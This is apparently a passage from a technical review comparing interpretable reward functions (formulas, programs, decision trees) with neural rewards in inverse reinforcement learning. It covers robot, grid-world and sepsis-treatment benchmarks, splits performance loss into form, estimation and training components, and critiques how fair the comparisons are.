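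A reward can also contain useful information that training doesn't use. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the dense reward got 38.4% of the mathematics questions right. Accuracy rose to 55.7% when the model wrote 16 answers to each question and the same reward was used to pick the best one.

Denser rewards are better for finding where an answer goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each correct mathematics solution in a set and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With dense rewards, the drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of solutions, depending on the model, or 36 to 54 percentage points above chance. A sparse reward cannot locate an error this way because it gives only one score for the whole solution.

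## Performance lost in benchmark comparisons

Agents trained on readable rewards have usually earned less than agents trained on the true reward, but often more than agents trained on neural rewards. On simulated walking and running robots, agents trained on short formulas and programs earned 73% to 98% of the return of agents trained on the true reward, apart from one doubtful result above 100%. However, these comparisons come from the papers that proposed the readable rewards, and several details of their set-ups favoured those rewards.

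### Simulated robots

Baimukashev and colleagues trained agents on formulas of 10 to 20 terms and on several alternatives, then scored every agent with the hidden true reward. The expert was an agent trained directly on that reward. The table gives each return, with the share of expert return kept in brackets:

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (expert) | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |
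| Formula | 5,514 (81%) | 3,108 (73%) | 2,110 (73%) | 2,236 (113%) |
| Linear, all state variables | 4,923 (72%) | 1,157 (27%) | 1,222 (42%) | 1,681 (85%) |
| Hand-picked features | 4,991 (73%) | 1,233 (29%) | 975 (34%) | 1,095 (56%) |
| AIRL | 5,264 (77%) | 1,856 (44%) | 1,289 (44%) | −1,189 |
| GAIL | 2,186 (32%) | 872 (21%) | 628 (22%) | −389 |

The formula did best on all four robots. Its lead over AIRL was 4 percentage points on HalfCheetah and nearly 30 on Walker2d and Hopper. On Ant, the gap of 266 between the learner's and the expert's returns could easily be chance, since both had standard deviations of more than 900, so the 113% score does not mean that the formula improved on the true reward.

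The linear reward and the formula are about the same length. What their terms could express affected performance much more than the number of terms. On Walker2d, the linear reward has 17 weights and kept 27% of the expert's return, while the formula has 16 terms and kept 73%.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE's programs in a similar way. They trained every agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the percentages here compare each agent with one trained on the true reward:

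| Reward | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2,212 | 2,675 | 6,239 | 6,455 |
| GRACE, written by GPT-4o | 2,143 (97%) | 2,072 (77%) | 5,707 (91%) | 5,809 (90%) |
| GRACE, written by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2,106 (95%) | 2,229 (83%) | 6,085 (98%) | 5,921 (92%) |
| GAIL, 10 demonstrations | 1,902 (86%) | 790 (30%) | 3,871 (62%) | 4,772 (74%) |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2,056 (93%) | 1,982 (74%) | 5,521 (88%) | 6,521 (101%) |
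| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2,028 (92%) | 2,108 (79%) | 4,308 (69%) | 6,512 (101%) |

With 200 demonstrations on Humanoid, GRACE's programs scored about 600 to 700 points less than the two neural methods, although Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE "consistently matches or outperforms baselines across all tasks". Each score is an average over five random seeds, and the gap is three to five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

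On the other three robots, GRACE scored higher than GAIL with 200 demonstrations, but every gap was smaller than two standard errors. The Walker scores are particularly uncertain, with a standard deviation across seeds of 576 for GPT-4o's program and 600 for Qwen's, about twice the 292 for the true reward.

### Grid tasks

In BabyAI, the collection of small grid tasks with written instructions, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Sapora and colleagues measured how often each agent succeeded after 10 million training steps:

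| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

On the 13 tasks not listed, GRACE and the true reward scored within 0.05 of each other. GRACE's average is slightly higher because it did much better on three tasks, probably because its programs give partial rewards, which make training easier, and not because they describe the goal better.

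The comparison is most informative on the three new tasks, because the language model cannot have seen their rewards before. But on two of them, even agents trained with the true reward succeeded in at most 9% of episodes, so those results show almost nothing about GRACE. On the third, OpenMatchingDoor, agents trained with GRACE's reward reached only 44% of the success rate achieved with the true reward.

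Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on a single reward program for all the tasks. These agents succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. All three methods' averages on the separate tasks are quite different from these figures. The true reward's average, for example, is only 0.68. The combined test may have used a different mix of tasks or a different training set-up, so its results do not belong in the same average as those from the separate tasks.

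Zhou and Li published learning curves for their fill-in-the-blanks programs instead of final scores, so exact figures are not available. The maximum return in their tasks is 1. On DoorKey, agents reached at least 0.8 with either one or ten demonstrations. GAIL and GAN-GCL, an adversarial predecessor of AIRL, stayed close to zero with ten demonstrations. Both also failed on KeyCorridor.

Zhou and Li then reused a program learned on an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid to train agents on a 16 × 16 grid, and a program learned in a two-room maze to train agents in a maze with up to nine rooms. These agents needed fewer steps to reach high returns than agents trained on the environment's own reward, which is given only for success.

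Agents trained on Topper and colleagues' reward machines matched or beat a deliberately noisy expert. Topper and colleagues compared the agents only with this expert, not with agents trained on a neural reward.

### Treatment decisions

In the sepsis simulator, Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of reward within the same training method, which makes this the cleanest test of form. They used 5,000 trajectories from an optimal expert and gave the method an exact model of the environment. In one version the true reward was a sum of curves, one per feature, and in the other it was a weighted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true returns were:

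| Learned reward | True reward made of curves | True reward linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 1.698 (99%) |
| One curve per feature | −0.894 | 1.682 (98%) |
| Neural network | −0.947 | 1.687 (99%) |
| Expert | −0.883 | 1.708 |

The curves and the network did about equally well in both versions. The linear reward did as well as the others when the true reward was linear, but very badly when it was curved. The returns in the first column are negative, so shares of the expert's return would be misleading. In absolute terms, the linear reward fell 5.57 short of the expert, the network 0.06 and the curves 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.5, the pattern was the same, but the linear reward's gap was only 0.65.

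Chang and colleagues compared seven methods, from plain behavioral cloning to neural rewards, on hospital records, where the true return is unknown. All seven matched the clinicians' recorded treatment between 72.0% and 74.8% of the time. The linear reward was at the top of that range, although it contradicted medical guidelines. Agreement with clinicians is therefore poor at detecting a performance loss caused by the form of the reward.

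In this setting, the only readable reward with a sizeable loss is Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's decision tree, which scored 64% against a deep network's 71%. If the network had access to more than the tree's five features, part of the gap comes from the missing features rather than from using a tree.

### Three sources of loss

An agent can fall short for three reasons, which call for different remedies. Let J(r) be the true return of the best policy for a reward r. Let r* be the true reward, r₁ the reward of the chosen form that gives the highest J, and r₂ the reward that the method actually learned. The total loss is then the sum of three parts:

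| Part | Definition | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Form loss | J(r*) − J(r₁) | No formula, tree or program of the allowed kind expresses the goal |
| Estimation loss | J(r₁) − J(r₂) | Few or unrepresentative demonstrations, or a poor search |
| Training loss | J(r₂) − the agent's true return | The agent does not find the best policy for the learned reward |

Form loss and estimation loss cannot be negative, but training loss can. For example, the corridor reward that gives 1 for docking and 0.9 for entering cell 3 has a best policy that never docks, so the estimation loss is 0.81. If a half-trained agent walks from cell 1 to the dock, its true return is 0.81 and its training loss is −0.81, so the total loss is zero even though the reward is wrong.

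In the sepsis simulator, most of the linear reward's 5.57 shortfall when the true reward was curved is probably form loss. When the true reward was linear, all three kinds of reward came within 0.03 of the expert, so estimation and training caused little loss there. The exact amount of form loss is uncertain because Chang and colleagues did not search for the linear reward with the best true return. An older method that also learns linear rewards did slightly better, at −6.112.

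The formula for HalfCheetah probably has little form loss, because a single term in forward speed can express the reward for distance, though not the torque penalty. The linear reward also included speed, but kept only 72% of the expert's return. Unless the torque penalty makes up much of that return, most of the loss came from estimating the weights or from training. Training an agent on forward speed alone would be a simple way to check this.

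On Walker2d and Hopper, the linear reward may have done poorly because it has no constant term. Baimukashev and colleagues standardise the state variables, so a weighted sum of them is zero on average. If speed has a positive weight, a policy early in training that moves more slowly than average can get a negative reward at almost every step. Falling ends the episode on these two robots, so the policy can get a higher total reward by falling early. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when it falls, which would fit the linear reward's much better result there. However, Ant's episodes can also end early, and the linear reward still kept 85% of the return there, so the missing constant is at most part of the explanation.

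GRACE loses almost no performance on these tasks from the form of its reward, because a Python function can express nearly any rule over the inputs. Its shortfall on Humanoid must therefore come from the search for a reward function or from training, and Sapora and colleagues suspect the search.

The cause of the result on OpenMatchingDoor is harder to identify. GRACE's program classified the recorded states with perfect accuracy, but random agents may seldom open the wrong door, so the examples may not have ruled out a program that rewards opening any door. The program may also be right but hard to learn from. Scoring the trained agents with GRACE's own reward would help to distinguish these explanations. High scores from agents that open the wrong door would mean that the program is wrong, while low scores would mean that training failed.

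A developer can also measure form loss directly in a benchmark by fitting the readable form to the true reward and training an agent on the result. If that agent does well but an agent trained on the learned reward does not, despite optimising its reward equally well, the difference is estimation loss. More demonstrations should then help if they cover new situations.

Zhou and Li's programs illustrate estimation loss. In the large version of ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li filled the blanks in their programs with random values that satisfied the engineer's constraints. Agents trained on the resulting programs learned at a competitive rate at first, but their performance tended to fall as training continued. Programs with the same code but inferred values did not have this problem, so the difference came from the values.

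### Why a restricted form can win with little data

A restricted reward can beat a more flexible one because it has fewer quantities to estimate. In ordinary least-squares regression, for example, estimating p weights from n independent examples with a noise variance of 1 adds an average squared error of p/n. Suppose a model with 609 weights can express the truth exactly, while a formula with 12 weights can only approximate it, which adds an error of 0.5 regardless of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the errors are 0.512 for the formula and 0.609 for the larger model. With 10,000, they are 0.501 and 0.061. The larger model is more accurate above about 1,194 examples.

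GAIL's results on the robots follow the same pattern, although inverse reinforcement learning is not ordinary regression and neural networks often behave as if they had fewer parameters than they do. Going from 10 to 200 demonstrations raised GAIL's share from 30% to 74% on Walker and from 74% to 101% on Humanoid. On Humanoid, GAIL was well below GRACE with 10 demonstrations and above it with 200.

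Baimukashev and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their formula outperforms AIRL and GAIL. They list the reward networks of those two methods as having 609 parameters, which is the size of a network with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units. The same design would have 417 parameters for Hopper's 11 state variables and 929 for Ant's 27, so 609 cannot be right for all four robots if the inputs are the state variables.

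Even 929 parameters is a small number for 150 recorded runs, which contain many thousands of steps. If the networks learned from those runs, overfitting alone is unlikely to explain AIRL's return of −1,189 on Ant. Unstable adversarial training or badly chosen settings are at least as plausible.

Restricted forms also use knowledge from outside the demonstrations, such as the list of events that an engineer writes for Zhou and Li's method. A neural reward has to learn the same things from the demonstrations. Giving the network the engineer's list as input would show how much of the advantage comes from that knowledge and how much from the readable form.

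A network can be regularised without becoming readable. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that models with many parameters overfit most to scarce demonstrations, and their penalty for features that the experts do not share improved neural rewards on three of five robots. If a readable reward outperforms an unpenalised network, regularisation could therefore also have produced the gain.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

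The methods often had unequal amounts of data. In BabyAI, GRACE had 8 demonstrations and GAIL had 2,000, which makes GRACE's lead more impressive. For the robot tasks, Sapora and colleagues' table lists 10 or 200 demonstrations for the neural methods but gives no number for GRACE. Baimukashev and colleagues used 150 demonstrations for their formula and do not state how many AIRL and GAIL received, although they attribute part of the formula's advantage to needing less data.

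The inputs also differed in BabyAI. GRACE's programs read a table of objects, while GAIL's reward network, a small vision-language model, was given pictures of the grid and had to learn to recognise keys and doors as well as infer the goal. Giving the network the same table would make the comparison fairer. In the robot tasks, both kinds of reward used physical measurements such as joint angles and speeds, which a simulator provides without error. A real robot would have to estimate many of them from cameras and other sensors.

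Robots with the same name can also get very different scores in different simulators. On Ant, agents trained on the true reward had a return of 1,970 in Baimukashev and colleagues' set-up and 6,239 in Sapora and colleagues', which used the Brax simulator. Comparing GRACE's 5,707 with the formula's 2,236 would therefore be meaningless. Shares of the true reward's return are easier to compare across papers, but they still depend on how well the agent trained on the true reward did, and every other method looks better if that agent stopped improving early.

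AIRL's results vary so much between papers that they raise doubts about the baselines:

| Robot | AIRL's share in the formula study | AIRL's share in the GRACE study |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 44% | 92% |
| Walker | 44% | 79% |
| Ant | negative return | 69% |

In Fu and colleagues' original AIRL experiments, the state-only version kept 71% of performance on another simulated ant. The formula kept 73% on Hopper and Walker2d, far more than AIRL in the same study but less than AIRL in the GRACE study. GAIL also did better in the GRACE study, where it kept 86% on Hopper with only 10 demonstrations, compared with 22% in the formula study.

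Different simulators, amounts of data and settings could all contribute to these differences. Baimukashev and colleagues describe a thorough search for good settings for their reinforcement learning and IRL, but do not make clear whether it covered AIRL and GAIL. Orsini and colleagues' large study of adversarial imitation found that settings can change results considerably, so a baseline run with default settings may perform much worse than the method can.

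The studies also used few seeds. The formula study used three and the GRACE robot study used five, and the published BabyAI success rates have no measure of spread. A difference such as 0.22 against 0.30 on the Open task may be due to chance. The gaps of 30 percentage points on Walker2d and Hopper are less likely to be due to chance, but extra seeds would not correct a badly tuned baseline.

The published scores may also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, by making the neural rewards look more reusable than they are. The scores for GAIL and AIRL probably come from the policies trained alongside the rewards. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, such a policy did far better than a new agent trained on the finished reward, and the same may have happened on the robots. Training new agents on every finished reward would show whether it did.

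### Newer neural methods

GAIL and AIRL are old baselines, from 2016 and 2017. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list about a dozen later neural approaches to IRL and imitation, none of which appears in the comparisons above. Some learn action values directly, some update the reward and the policy in a single loop, and others use diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

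The method of Chen and colleagues avoids the alternation between reward and policy that makes adversarial training slow and unstable. It works in stages:

1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. This network turns random noise into an expert-like action in small steps, and in doing so learns which small changes make an action more probable.
2. Use these directions to learn the action value Q(s, a). For a maximum-entropy expert, after allowing for a chosen reference policy, an action becomes more probable in the same direction as its value rises.
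3. Estimate the state value V(s) from Q, then correct both by an amount that depends on the state.
4. Calculate the reward from r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The correction in step 3 is necessary because the expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined. Changing these numbers only adds shaping, which affects how dense the reward looks but not how the expert behaves.

Chen and colleagues report that their method matches or beats leading methods at recovering rewards, and in most settings trains two to three times as fast as the fastest of them. They tested it on a maze, a robot kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block. The formulas and programs were tested on different tasks, so these results do not show whether the new method would beat a readable reward. They do mean that beating GAIL or AIRL is not evidence of beating current neural methods.

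A readable reward might benefit from this approach because step 4 fits the reward to values that are already fixed. A tree or a short formula could therefore replace the network without depending on a changing learner. The earlier stages would still be neural, and the tree or formula would stay short only if the shaping were removed or kept separate.

### Do readable rewards cost performance?

Most of the interpretable rewards performed worse than the true reward, typically losing between 2% and 27% of the return on the robot tasks. The evidence that they perform worse than neural rewards is much weaker. GRACE scored about 10 percentage points lower than the neural reward on Humanoid, and the clinical decision tree was 7 points less accurate. In most other comparisons, the interpretable reward matched or beat the neural one, but the neural baseline was often old, poorly matched or possibly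 badly tuned.

The choice of tasks also makes the performance loss look small. Engineers wrote the true rewards in these benchmarks as short rules, such as a reward for moving forward with a penalty for strong torques, or a check that the agent has reached the red ball, so a readable reward function can express them almost by construction. Chang and colleagues even built one of their true rewards as a sum of curves, the exact form that their method learns.

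A person's goals may have no such short description. A driver's comfort could depend on dozens of interacting details of traffic, weather and passengers, and a short formula might miss many of them. A large enough network trained on enough demonstrations could capture some of those details. The robot benchmarks cannot measure this loss in performance, because a short formula can describe nearly all of what their experts were pursuing.

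The performance loss is also likely to be larger when the reward depends on images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find a cat, which a trained network can recognise easily but which is very hard to define in code. They propose programs that call an image recogniser, or programs that include a small trainable network for the part that is hard to write. Either could recover much of the lost performance, but part of the reward would again be unreadable.

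A more convincing benchmark would include at least one true reward with no short description, such as a large network trained on human ratings. All methods would receive the same demonstrations, inputs and tuning effort. The experimenters would repeat the test with different numbers of demonstrations and train new agents on every learned reward. If a neural reward outperformed the readable one only after thousands of demonstrations, a developer with fifty would still have good reason to choose the readable one.
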